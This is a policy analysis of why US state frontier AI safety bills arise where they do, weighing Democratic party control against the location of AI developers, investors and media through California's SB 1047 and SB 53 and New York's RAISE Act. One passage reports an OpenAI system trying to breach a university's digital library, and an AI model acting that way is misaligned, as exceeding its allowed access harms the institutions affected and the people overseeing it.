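# Why State Frontier AI Bills Arise Where They Do: Party Control and the Location of the AI Industry

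## The question, the bills and the competing explanations

Frontier AI bills are proposed state laws that would place duties on companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The duties are meant to lower the risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. Congress has not passed such a law, but California, New York and Illinois have. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers these three statutes.

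In all three states, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature (a trifecta) when the law passed. California also has the headquarters of most frontier developers, and New York has many of their investors and much of the press that covers them. This pattern has two possible explanations. The party explanation is that frontier bills arise and pass where Democrats govern, because Democrats favour this kind of regulation. The location explanation is that the bills arise where AI developers, investors and technology media cluster. Illinois fits the party explanation better because it has no major developer, but lawmakers have also filed frontier bills in several states that Democrats did not control.

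Filing a bill, passing it and signing it may have different causes. A single legislator can file a bill, but passing it takes a majority in each chamber, and the governor alone decides whether to sign it. A Democrat wrote California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, and a Democratic legislature passed it, but the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.

### What counts as a frontier bill

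Most frontier bills apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations. Several bills impose their main duties only on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The bills address large-scale harm, which in California's law means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

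*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of six state bills with European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties common to all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (with redactions if needed), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and mitigates the risks it finds. Such rules cover few companies. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, from OpenAI and xAI, but the true count may be higher because developers seldom publish the relevant figure.

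The standard example of a state frontier AI bill is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It is milder than SB 1047, as are most similar state bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after SB 1047 was vetoed, state frontier bills moved away from liability and towards transparency.

A high-risk AI bill covers AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and mainly targets discrimination. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the model for this type until May 2026, when the state repealed and replaced it before it had taken effect, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an overview from Engine, a startup lobby group. A chatbot bill covers how a conversational product treats its users. California's SB 243, for instance, requires that minors be reminded every three hours that the chatbot is artificial. *The State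 of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) separates the types in the same way, and counts only 2.9 percent of the state AI bills it classified as frontier bills.

Counting all types of AI legislation together would hide the party pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026, about 69 percent of states with Democratic trifectas and 61 percent of those with Republican trifectas had enacted some AI law that year. Republican states were slightly ahead on chatbot laws, eight to six. Any large party gap in frontier legislation is therefore specific to that type, and a general Democratic preference for AI rules would not explain it.

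The types overlap in places. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and one in Illinois, also called for child protection plans from developers. These are still frontier bills because their duties on catastrophic risk would stand without the children's provisions. Vermont's H.341 is harder to place because it combines rules on powerful models with rules on automated decisions.

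### The bills, 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main frontier bills of the period. It starts from *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and current to 3 March 2026. The tracker's code for frontier models covers any bill on foundation models, which is a wider class. The table omits two Virginia bills that carry this code because Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who write for IAPP, do not count Virginia among the states addressing catastrophic risk. It also omits Vermont's mixed bill. Party control is shown for the year of each bill. The tracker does not list sponsors, and a dash means that the sponsor's party is unconfirmed.

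| Year | State and bill | Party control | Lead sponsor's party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Democratic | Democratic | Passed; governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| 2025 | California SB 53 | Democratic | Democratic | Passed; governor signed it in September 2025 |
| 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Democratic | Democratic | Passed in June 2025; governor signed it in December 2025, on condition of later amendments |
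| 2025 | Illinois HB 3506 | Democratic | Democratic | Did not become law |
| 2025 | Rhode Island H 5224 | Democratic | — | Did not become law |
| 2025 | Massachusetts S 2630 | Democratic | — | Still at an early stage in June 2026 |
| 2025 | Michigan HB 4668 | Divided | Republican | Not close to approval in June 2026 |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 3261, SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Democratic | — | Did not become law; SB 315 did |
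| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Democratic | Democratic | Passed; law by August 2026 |
| 2026 | Connecticut SB 5 | Democratic | Democratic | Law, but on frontier models it only protects whistleblowers |
| 2026 | Utah HB 286 | Republican | Republican | Cleared a House committee; died in the Senate |
| 2026 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Republican governor, formally nonpartisan legislature | None on the ballot | Did not become law |
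| 2026 | Tennessee HB 1898 | Republican | — | Did not become law |

The August date for Illinois comes from Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list that has SB 315 among enacted measures on August 3. Connecticut's SB 5 is a borderline case. Engine describes it as regulating frontier developers, but Brennen points out that it does not require risk assessments, critical incident reports or audits. Tam's *United States*, a summary for businesses, also treats it as narrower than the other three laws. It is best left out of the count of full frontier laws.

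That leaves three such laws, all in states with Democratic trifectas in 2026. The other thirteen of the sixteen Democratic trifectas have none, and neither do the remaining thirty-four states. Filing was much less concentrated in Democratic states, with four of the ten states in the table outside Democratic control.

State officials plan more bills for 2027. In New Mexico, the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and a Democratic representative, Linda Serrato, have announced one, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in* (2026). In California, the Democratic senator Josh Becker has announced a bill that would make large developers devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

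The party column will also soon be out of date. Virginia did not come under full Democratic control until the 2026 session, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats took full control of six more states in that month's elections. A state that failed to pass a frontier bill under one party may soon have a chance to try again under the other.

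### Where the AI industry is

"The AI industry" can mean head offices, venture funds, data centres or newsrooms, and states rank differently on each. The rankings below are coarse because they are based on company and newsroom addresses and the familiar order of states for venture capital and data centres, rather than on a single count.

| State | Headquarters of frontier developers | AI venture investment | Large data centres | Technology media |
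|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | First, by a wide margin | Many, though not the most | Specialist outlets in and around San Francisco |
| New York | None of the largest; branch offices of several | A distant second | Few | National newspapers, business news and magazines |
| Washington | Microsoft and Amazon | Modest | Many | Little |
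| Massachusetts | None of the largest | Substantial, much of it near the universities | Few | Some |
| Texas | SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Modest | Among the most, and growing fast | Little |
| Virginia | None | Small | The most | Little, though Washington's policy press is next door |
| Illinois | None of the largest | Modest | Many, around Chicago | Some |

No other state compares with California as a headquarters for the AI industry. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as an effort by the state that gave rise to Silicon Valley to try out rules for its own creations, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* places the same law in the industry's "California backyard". New York's position is weaker than people often assume. Engine pairs it with California as the two states "most central to AI development", which is fair for money and attention but much less so for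 development itself. The large developers have offices in New York City, and finance and the national press are there, but decisions about what to train and when to release it are made mostly on the West Coast.

New York is a strong case for the location explanation if the presence of investors and journalists is enough, but at best a partial one if the explanation depends on the presence of developers. Any version of the explanation that switches measures from state to state is suspect.

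Data centres are the least promising of the four measures because they would make Virginia and Texas, two states without frontier laws, the leading host states, ahead of New York. They may still matter because they give a state something physical to regulate. The New Mexico proposal, for example, would require the owners of data centres in the state to alert the authorities when they detect anomalous use by their AI customers.

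### The party explanation

The simple form of the party explanation is that Democrats are readier to regulate companies, so Democratic legislators file frontier bills, Democratic majorities pass them and Democratic governors sign them. Brennen writes of the 2026 sessions that "blue states are slowly advancing frontier model regulation". Sponsorship of AI bills in general also fits this explanation. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than three quarters of all AI bills in 2025. They also found that Democratic bills tended towards transparency and consumer protection, while Republican bills often dealt with liability protections and government use.

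The party explanation is weakest on where bills are filed. Republicans sponsored the bills in Michigan and Utah, and the Utah bill had the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and a similar structure. A second version of the explanation, which fits these cases better, is that state Republicans may well want such laws but their national party stops them. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill, HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported, and it then died in the Senate.

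Both versions would produce the same table of enacted laws, but they have different implications. If Republican legislators dislike frontier regulation, little will change in their states until voters replace them. If they are deferring to a president, bills that already have support could pass once he leaves office or changes his mind. The administration has also pressed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and legislators who expect it have less reason to work on a bill, whatever their own views.

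Neither version accounts for Newsom's veto of SB 1047, or for the Democratic states that did nothing.

### The location explanation, taken apart

Living near the AI industry could lead to legislation through at least three mechanisms, and they do not stand or fall together.

One explanation is that a state with AI companies also has researchers who understand the models, activists who worry about them and donors who pay for campaigns, and legislators there meet these people without trying. The clearest sign of this is in California. After his veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its authors and reviewers included scholars from Stanford and Berkeley. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credited the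 group's recommendations for the new provisions of SB 53. Becker has also been hosting a forum with AI experts on gaps in safety research.

But legislators can consult experts who live elsewhere. The report's reviewers also came from Harvard, New York University and a research institute in Quebec, and Torrez and Serrato consulted specialists at Berkeley and Stanford while drafting in New Mexico. CSIS found that the same companies, academics and civil society groups, sometimes with the same philanthropic funders, worked on frontier rules in multiple jurisdictions, and that state lawmakers coordinated with each other. If these experts are available to any legislator, being near them might explain which state went first but would explain little about the states that followed.

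Another mechanism is lawmakers' belief that they can reach the companies. A developer with its head office and thousands of staff in a state cannot easily ignore that state's attorney general. The legal advantage is smaller than it seems, because frontier bills cover developers based on compute and revenue, regardless of where they are located. But the belief is what matters for filing a bill, and lawmakers can form it in other states too. In New Mexico it came from an incident in May 2026, when an OpenAI system tried to breach the digital library of the University of New Mexico. The university learned of the attempt four months later from a newspaper. Torrez has since asked OpenAI for documents and reserved the right to sue the company under the state's consumer law, so he evidently does not think it must be headquartered in his state for him to sue.

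Companies may also ask for rules. A developer that already writes safety frameworks loses little from a law that requires them, and gains if competitors must do the same or if one standard replaces several. OpenAI opposed earlier frontier bills and then endorsed the one in Illinois. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that OpenAI sees the three similar laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". By October it was circulating a federal draft that would override some state laws, including California's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

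These requests do not fit well with an explanation based on location. OpenAI gave its support in a state where it is not headquartered, and Anthropic prefers Congress as the forum. Company support may explain much of why a bill passes, but it explains less about where bills pass.

### Why a host state might do less

Location could also have the opposite effect, leading a host state (here, one with the headquarters of a frontier developer) to pass fewer or weaker frontier laws than other states. Such a state has payrolls and tax revenue to lose, and its legislators hear from the companies more often than legislators elsewhere do.

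California also provides evidence for this. Newsom vetoed the stronger of the state's two bills, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the other, SB 53, before it became law. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require a third-party evaluator, but they removed the requirement before final passage. Illinois, which has no major developer to protect, enacted a mandatory audit, and the difference may reflect the industry's presence in California.

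Timing weakens the comparison. Illinois legislated after California and New York had settled the basic template and after OpenAI had changed its position, so a host state acting in 2026 might have kept the audit too. New York also dropped a third-party evaluation duty from its bill, even though it is hardly a host state when measured by headquarters.

This prediction is about whether bills pass, whether governors sign them and what they contain, not whether they are filed. It is therefore compatible with the idea that nearness to the industry prompts legislators to file bills. California could be the state most likely both to propose a frontier AI law and to dilute one.

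### Market size, legislatures and sponsors

Economic size, rather than party control or the industry's location, may explain some of the pattern. California, New York and Illinois all have large economies. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, and cites the three states' economic weight as another reason they may shape national policy. A legislator in a big state can reasonably hope to change what a company does everywhere. But Texas and Florida also have large economies and no frontier law, so size alone is not enough to produce one.

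Legislatures also differ in their capacity to produce bills. The legislatures of California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan sit for much of the year and have professional staff who can draft a technical bill and see it through several rounds of amendment. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the absence of a Texas bill in 2026 is weak evidence for any explanation. Most full-time legislatures are in large states, several of them Democratic, so the effect of capacity is hard to separate from the other explanations.

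Individual sponsors may also explain where bills arise. Wiener wrote both of California's bills, and without him the state might have had neither. He represents San Francisco, so his role also supports the location explanation. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's bill, once worked in sales at Google. He leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator from Vermont. A network like this can bring a bill to a state where neither party control nor industry presence would have predicted one. With about a dozen bills nationwide, a few energetic people could account for much of the pattern.

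### What each explanation predicts

The grid sorts states by party control up to the end of 2026 and by whether a frontier developer is headquartered there. "Protection" is the prediction that a host state shields its employers.

| | Host state | Not a host state |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | California, Washington. Party: filed, passed and signed. Location: filed early and often, passage likely, signature likely if the companies consent. Protection: filed, then stalled or weakened in the legislature, or vetoed. | Illinois, Massachusetts, Connecticut; New York on this measure. Party: filed, passed and signed, just as in a host state. Location: seldom filed, so little to pass or sign. Protection: no special push to file, but easier passage and signature, and stronger terms. |
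| No Democratic trifecta | Texas, through SpaceX. Party: seldom filed, no passage, a veto if one did pass. Location: filed despite the party in power, with better odds of passage and signature than in similar states. Protection: perhaps filed, but neither passed nor signed. | Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee, Michigan. Party: seldom filed, not passed, not signed. Location: the same. Protection: no local employer in the way, so passage and signature depend on other things. |

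Party control and industry location both predict a law in California, so a law there doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. States where the predictions differ are more informative. Illinois supports the party explanation because it is a Democratic state with a frontier law but no developer. A frontier bill in a Republican-controlled state with a developer would support the location explanation, and Texas is the only sizeable candidate.

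Washington has a Democratic trifecta and the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, so the party and location explanations each predict a frontier law there, but none had passed by the end of the 2026 session. Both explanations also predict few, if any, frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan, yet all four states have had them.

Both explanations could be partly right. The location of the AI industry might explain where the first bills came from, and party control might explain where bills became law once legislators elsewhere had a text to copy.

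## California: the state where most frontier developers are based

Party control and industry location both predict a frontier law in California, so the history of the state's two bills is more informative than the law itself. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The governor, the bills' author and the majority party were the same both times, so party control cannot explain why one bill failed and the other became law.

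### Where the idea came from

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote both bills, traces them to his district. When Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asked why he had taken up AI, he first said that he represents San Francisco, "the beating heart of AI innovation", and he used almost the same phrase at a Capitol Weekly event. He told Lawfare that a few years earlier, people he trusted who worked at AI labs or had founded startups asked him to talk about AI safety, and he ended up at a series of dinners and salons. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, reports that the author's former girlfriend once went to Wiener's office to explain the risk to him.

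These accounts support the location explanation, because people from the AI industry in Wiener's own city sought him out. In February 2024, when the bill was new, he told Semafor that he had spent nearly a year meeting people with differing views and had changed the text before introducing it. Given where his district is, he had braced for people to yell at him, but the early response was mostly friendly.

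In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that help develop it and campaign for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Economic Security California Action is the state branch of a national progressive organisation, and according to Astral Codex Ten it contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Encode Justice, a youth group founded by a California teenager, now has members in many countries. It also sponsored SB 53, with Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project.

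Some of the money behind the bill's supporters was local too. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder whose main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, funded other groups that supported the bill.

*The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article in Pirate Wires, says that Open Philanthropy had granted the Center nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to it, and claims that the Center drafted the bill "in all but name". But the article also quotes the Center's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said the Center set up its lobbying arm after many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. On that evidence, Wiener's role in drawing the Center into politics was as large as the Center's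 role in supplying his bill.

Registered supporters of SB 53 included three research organisations in Berkeley (Redwood Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for Human-Compatible AI), as well as groups from the Netherlands and Israel. People anywhere could endorse a California bill, but the conversations that led to one took place in San Francisco.

### What the two bills required

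SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training a model, developers had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it for dangerous capabilities.

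The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It required companies that rented out large amounts of computing power to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold but relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch".

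The committee had approved an earlier, stricter version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. Its analysis of 11 September 2025 lists what legislators then cut "to address opposition concerns". The table compares that version with SB 1047 and the final law.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 before the late cuts (2025) | SB 53 as signed (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
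| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Means of full shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who could change which developers the rules cover | A state agency, with a new board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

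SB 1047 would have set a maximum penalty for a first offence of at least $10 million for any covered model trained from scratch, and far more for the most expensive models. Other late cuts to SB 53 removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept developers' assessments of models used internally out of public view. Legislators also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so San Francisco cannot set stricter rules for the companies based there.

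### The industry as a reason to act and a reason for caution

Officials cited the state's AI industry in support of passing SB 1047, vetoing it and signing SB 53. The first legislative finding in SB 1047 is that California leads the world in AI innovation and research. A later finding is that AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction, and the last is that the state government has "an essential role" in avoiding the most severe risks while securing the benefits.

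Newsom (2024) started from a similar premise in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing that California "is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" and that he took seriously his responsibility to regulate them. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it might miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones. He also warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", though he did not claim that companies would leave or that the state would lose jobs.

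*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) repeated the count of 32 under the heading "California's AI dominance". It added that California had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York, and that more than half of the world's venture funding for AI and machine learning startups went to the Bay Area. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) argued that this leadership gave the state a chance to "provide a blueprint" for others, especially while there was no comprehensive federal policy.

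Newsom cited the same figure when he vetoed a bill one year and when he signed one the next, so the size of the industry cannot by itself explain the change. The count is also a poor measure of frontier development, because most of the world's 50 leading AI companies do not train models anywhere near the threshold.

Supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody wanted the bill to go further on small models, but this was wrong, at least by 2025. That year the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that SB 53 left out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. They described this as consistent with their position on SB 1047. All three associations speak for large companies. This does not show that Newsom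 took the argument for covering small developers from them, but the bill's business opponents could welcome it.

### What the companies and investors wanted

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several in August 2024. Legislators dropped a planned state division for frontier models and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits likely "outweigh its costs" but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Astral Codex Ten generously counts this as support.

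Investors were among the loudest opponents of SB 1047, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who gave $200,000 to help Governor Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against the bill. The blog relies on anonymous supporters of the bill for much of its story, and it does not show that Conway changed Newsom's mind.

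Business groups made the economic argument more directly than Newsom did. A director of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, warned against hamstringing "California's leading economic sector" in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. The Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group joined its appeal for a veto, as did several national organisations with no particular tie to the state, including NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses. A separate joint letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

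In 2025, Wiener instead appealed to the companies directly, worked with Newsom's office and built the new bill around the report the governor had commissioned, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it near the end of the session. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) described Anthropic as the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, which implies that Google did not.

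Companies that stayed silent on the bill did not necessarily support it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Companies can avoid the bad publicity of fighting a safety bill by letting an association do it for them. OpenAI was more positive after the bill became law. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if the state implemented it correctly.

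Anthropic wrote in its letter to the Assembly that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that without a legal duty, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. CSIS found that across the states, the most burdensome proposals failed, while those resembling existing industry practice became law.

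### Democrats on both sides

Some of the best-known opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats from the Bay Area. On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill, according to Government Technology. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto and Ro Khanna of Santa Clara represented Silicon Valley, and the other five came from elsewhere in the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose San Francisco seat overlaps with Wiener's district, also opposed the bill.

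Their reasons varied. The letter warned about open-source software, which anyone may download and change. Roll Call (2024) quoted its argument that developers could not completely control what users did with their models, and that certifying particular outcomes was difficult if not impossible without undermining users' rights. Lofgren wanted rules based on empirical data and thought the subject belonged to the federal government, a view she repeated when she praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Pelosi was among the critics who argued that the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

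These opponents belonged to the same party as Wiener, and Pelosi was from the same city. Their opposition suggests that party alone does not explain support for frontier regulation, and it fits the idea that politicians protect companies based in their districts. But five of the eight members who signed the letter did not represent Silicon Valley, and most of California's 40 or so House Democrats did not sign it. Members of Congress also have their own interest in keeping such rules at the federal level. Ambition may also have mattered, since Wiener had filed papers to run for Pelosi's seat by September 2025.

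The votes in Sacramento were not strictly partisan either. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly members in favour. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats, so at least a dozen must have voted no or not voted. An early version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0, which required at least seven Republican votes.

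These facts weaken the party explanation without refuting it. Democrats still cast most of the votes for SB 1047, which would have failed without them. Democratic control gave Wiener a legislature willing to pass a frontier bill, but the party was divided and the governor would not sign the stronger version.

### Does nearness start bills and weaken them?

Nearness to the AI industry may prompt bills, while the industry's importance as an employer may weaken them. California offers good evidence for the first effect. Sen. Scott Wiener's account, the location of the Center for AI Safety and the source of much of the center's money all link the state's legislation to San Francisco. A supporter quoted by Wiener's office called California "a natural place" to start because the technology had taken off there.

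Wiener himself gave another reason, though. He would have supported a federal law, but Congress had been slow to regulate technology, and he believed the state had a responsibility to lead. A legislator in any state could have reasoned the same way, but in San Francisco Wiener had early contact with people who could turn that general complaint into a bill about frontier models.

The evidence is mixed on whether the industry's presence in California weakened the state's bill. The Assembly committee's own explanation of the cuts to SB 53 makes clear that opposition weakened the text, but it is less clear that the opponents succeeded because they were California employers. Trade associations can lobby wherever a bill appears, and New York faced the same kind of pressure. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* reports that in June 2025 NetChoice asked New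 York's governor to veto the state's frontier bill. New York has few developer headquarters to protect, yet it also dropped its requirement for outside evaluation and later adopted much of California's text.

The AI industry was also divided between companies and the people who work for them. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agreed on the wording of a poll that found Californians in favour of the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among technology workers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The result deserves some caution because advocates of the bill publicised it, but it fits Wiener's account that lab employees first brought him the subject. Founders and investors, however, were prominent in the campaign for a veto, and Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, recalled that an AI "hacker house" celebrated the veto with a party. The actors'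 union SAG-AFTRA, which represents workers in another large California industry, wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

The experts who advised the state before SB 53 were also close to the industry. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford to help lead the group. She had campaigned against that bill, and her AI startup had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) noted. But the group's report stressed independent evaluation of models, and the Assembly committee recorded that the audit duty in SB 53 agreed with this advice. Legislators later deleted the audit duty, so that cut cannot be attributed to the experts.

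Nor does a large local industry always prevent strict rules. California had already regulated its technology companies with a broad privacy law in 2018.

### The laws of 2026

Newsom signed two more AI safety laws in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system for independent assessments of AI models. The state will set requirements for the assessors, including expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan are both Democrats whose districts include suburbs east of San Francisco Bay.

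At first sight, these laws closely fit the claim about employers. McNerney presents SB 813 as putting into law the expert group's advice on outside evaluation, which legislators had set aside when they cut the audit from SB 53. But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to undergo evaluation. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI added its support in the hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

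Endorsement is poor evidence of influence, however, and OpenAI's endorsement came too late to have shaped the text. The company had also endorsed the Illinois bill, which makes an outside audit compulsory, so its support for a voluntary system in California does not show that it would have opposed a stricter one. The two laws may also make it easier to require audits later, because a state first needs auditors it can trust.

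Still, this was the third year running in which California turned away from a compulsory audit, and by then Illinois had already passed one.

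## New York: investors, media and a large market, but few headquarters

New York passed the country's second frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), although none of the largest frontier developers is based there. If the AI industry's presence led to this law, it must have done so through the state's investors, branch offices or press.

### How the bill began

Alex Bores, a Democratic State Assembly member from Manhattan's East Side, wrote the bill, and Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and joined Palantir, a data analysis company, in 2014, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2025). He left over the company's work with US immigration enforcement, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* (2025), and then worked at startups.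 He says he is the first Democrat with a computer science degree elected at any level in New York. He said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that because of this background he "wasn't intimidated in diving into the issues".

Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comment. He circulated a second draft in December and introduced the bill in March 2025. He wrote the first draft while California's SB 1047 was still pending. Newsom vetoed that bill at the end of September 2024, so the veto cannot have first prompted Bores to act.

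SB 1047 did shape the text, however. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a January 2025 article first published by MIT Technology Review, compared Bores's unpublished draft with the California bill. Bores had kept the compute and cost thresholds, the safety plan and the outside audit, but left out the requirement for a full shutdown, the new state board and the public computing cluster. He said he had paid close attention to criticism of SB 1047 and thought some of it was in good faith.

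Bores said the companies' behaviour motivated him. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but he told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that they had not lived up to the spirit of those commitments. He said companies were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents. He argued that without a legal minimum, pressure to raise funds or meet quarterly targets would tempt them to take shortcuts.

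The sponsors' reasons for acting at the state level had little to do with New York in particular. Both preferred a federal law, but Gounardes joked that Congress could not legislate "out of a paper bag". In *Frontier Model Safety*, a mid-2025 talk to AI safety researchers, Bores argued that states act faster than Congress and pass far more bills. He said New York enacted 774 laws in 2023, while Congress enacted 27. He added that state politics allow unusual coalitions, that supporters have 50 legislatures to try, and that most state legislators answer their own phones.

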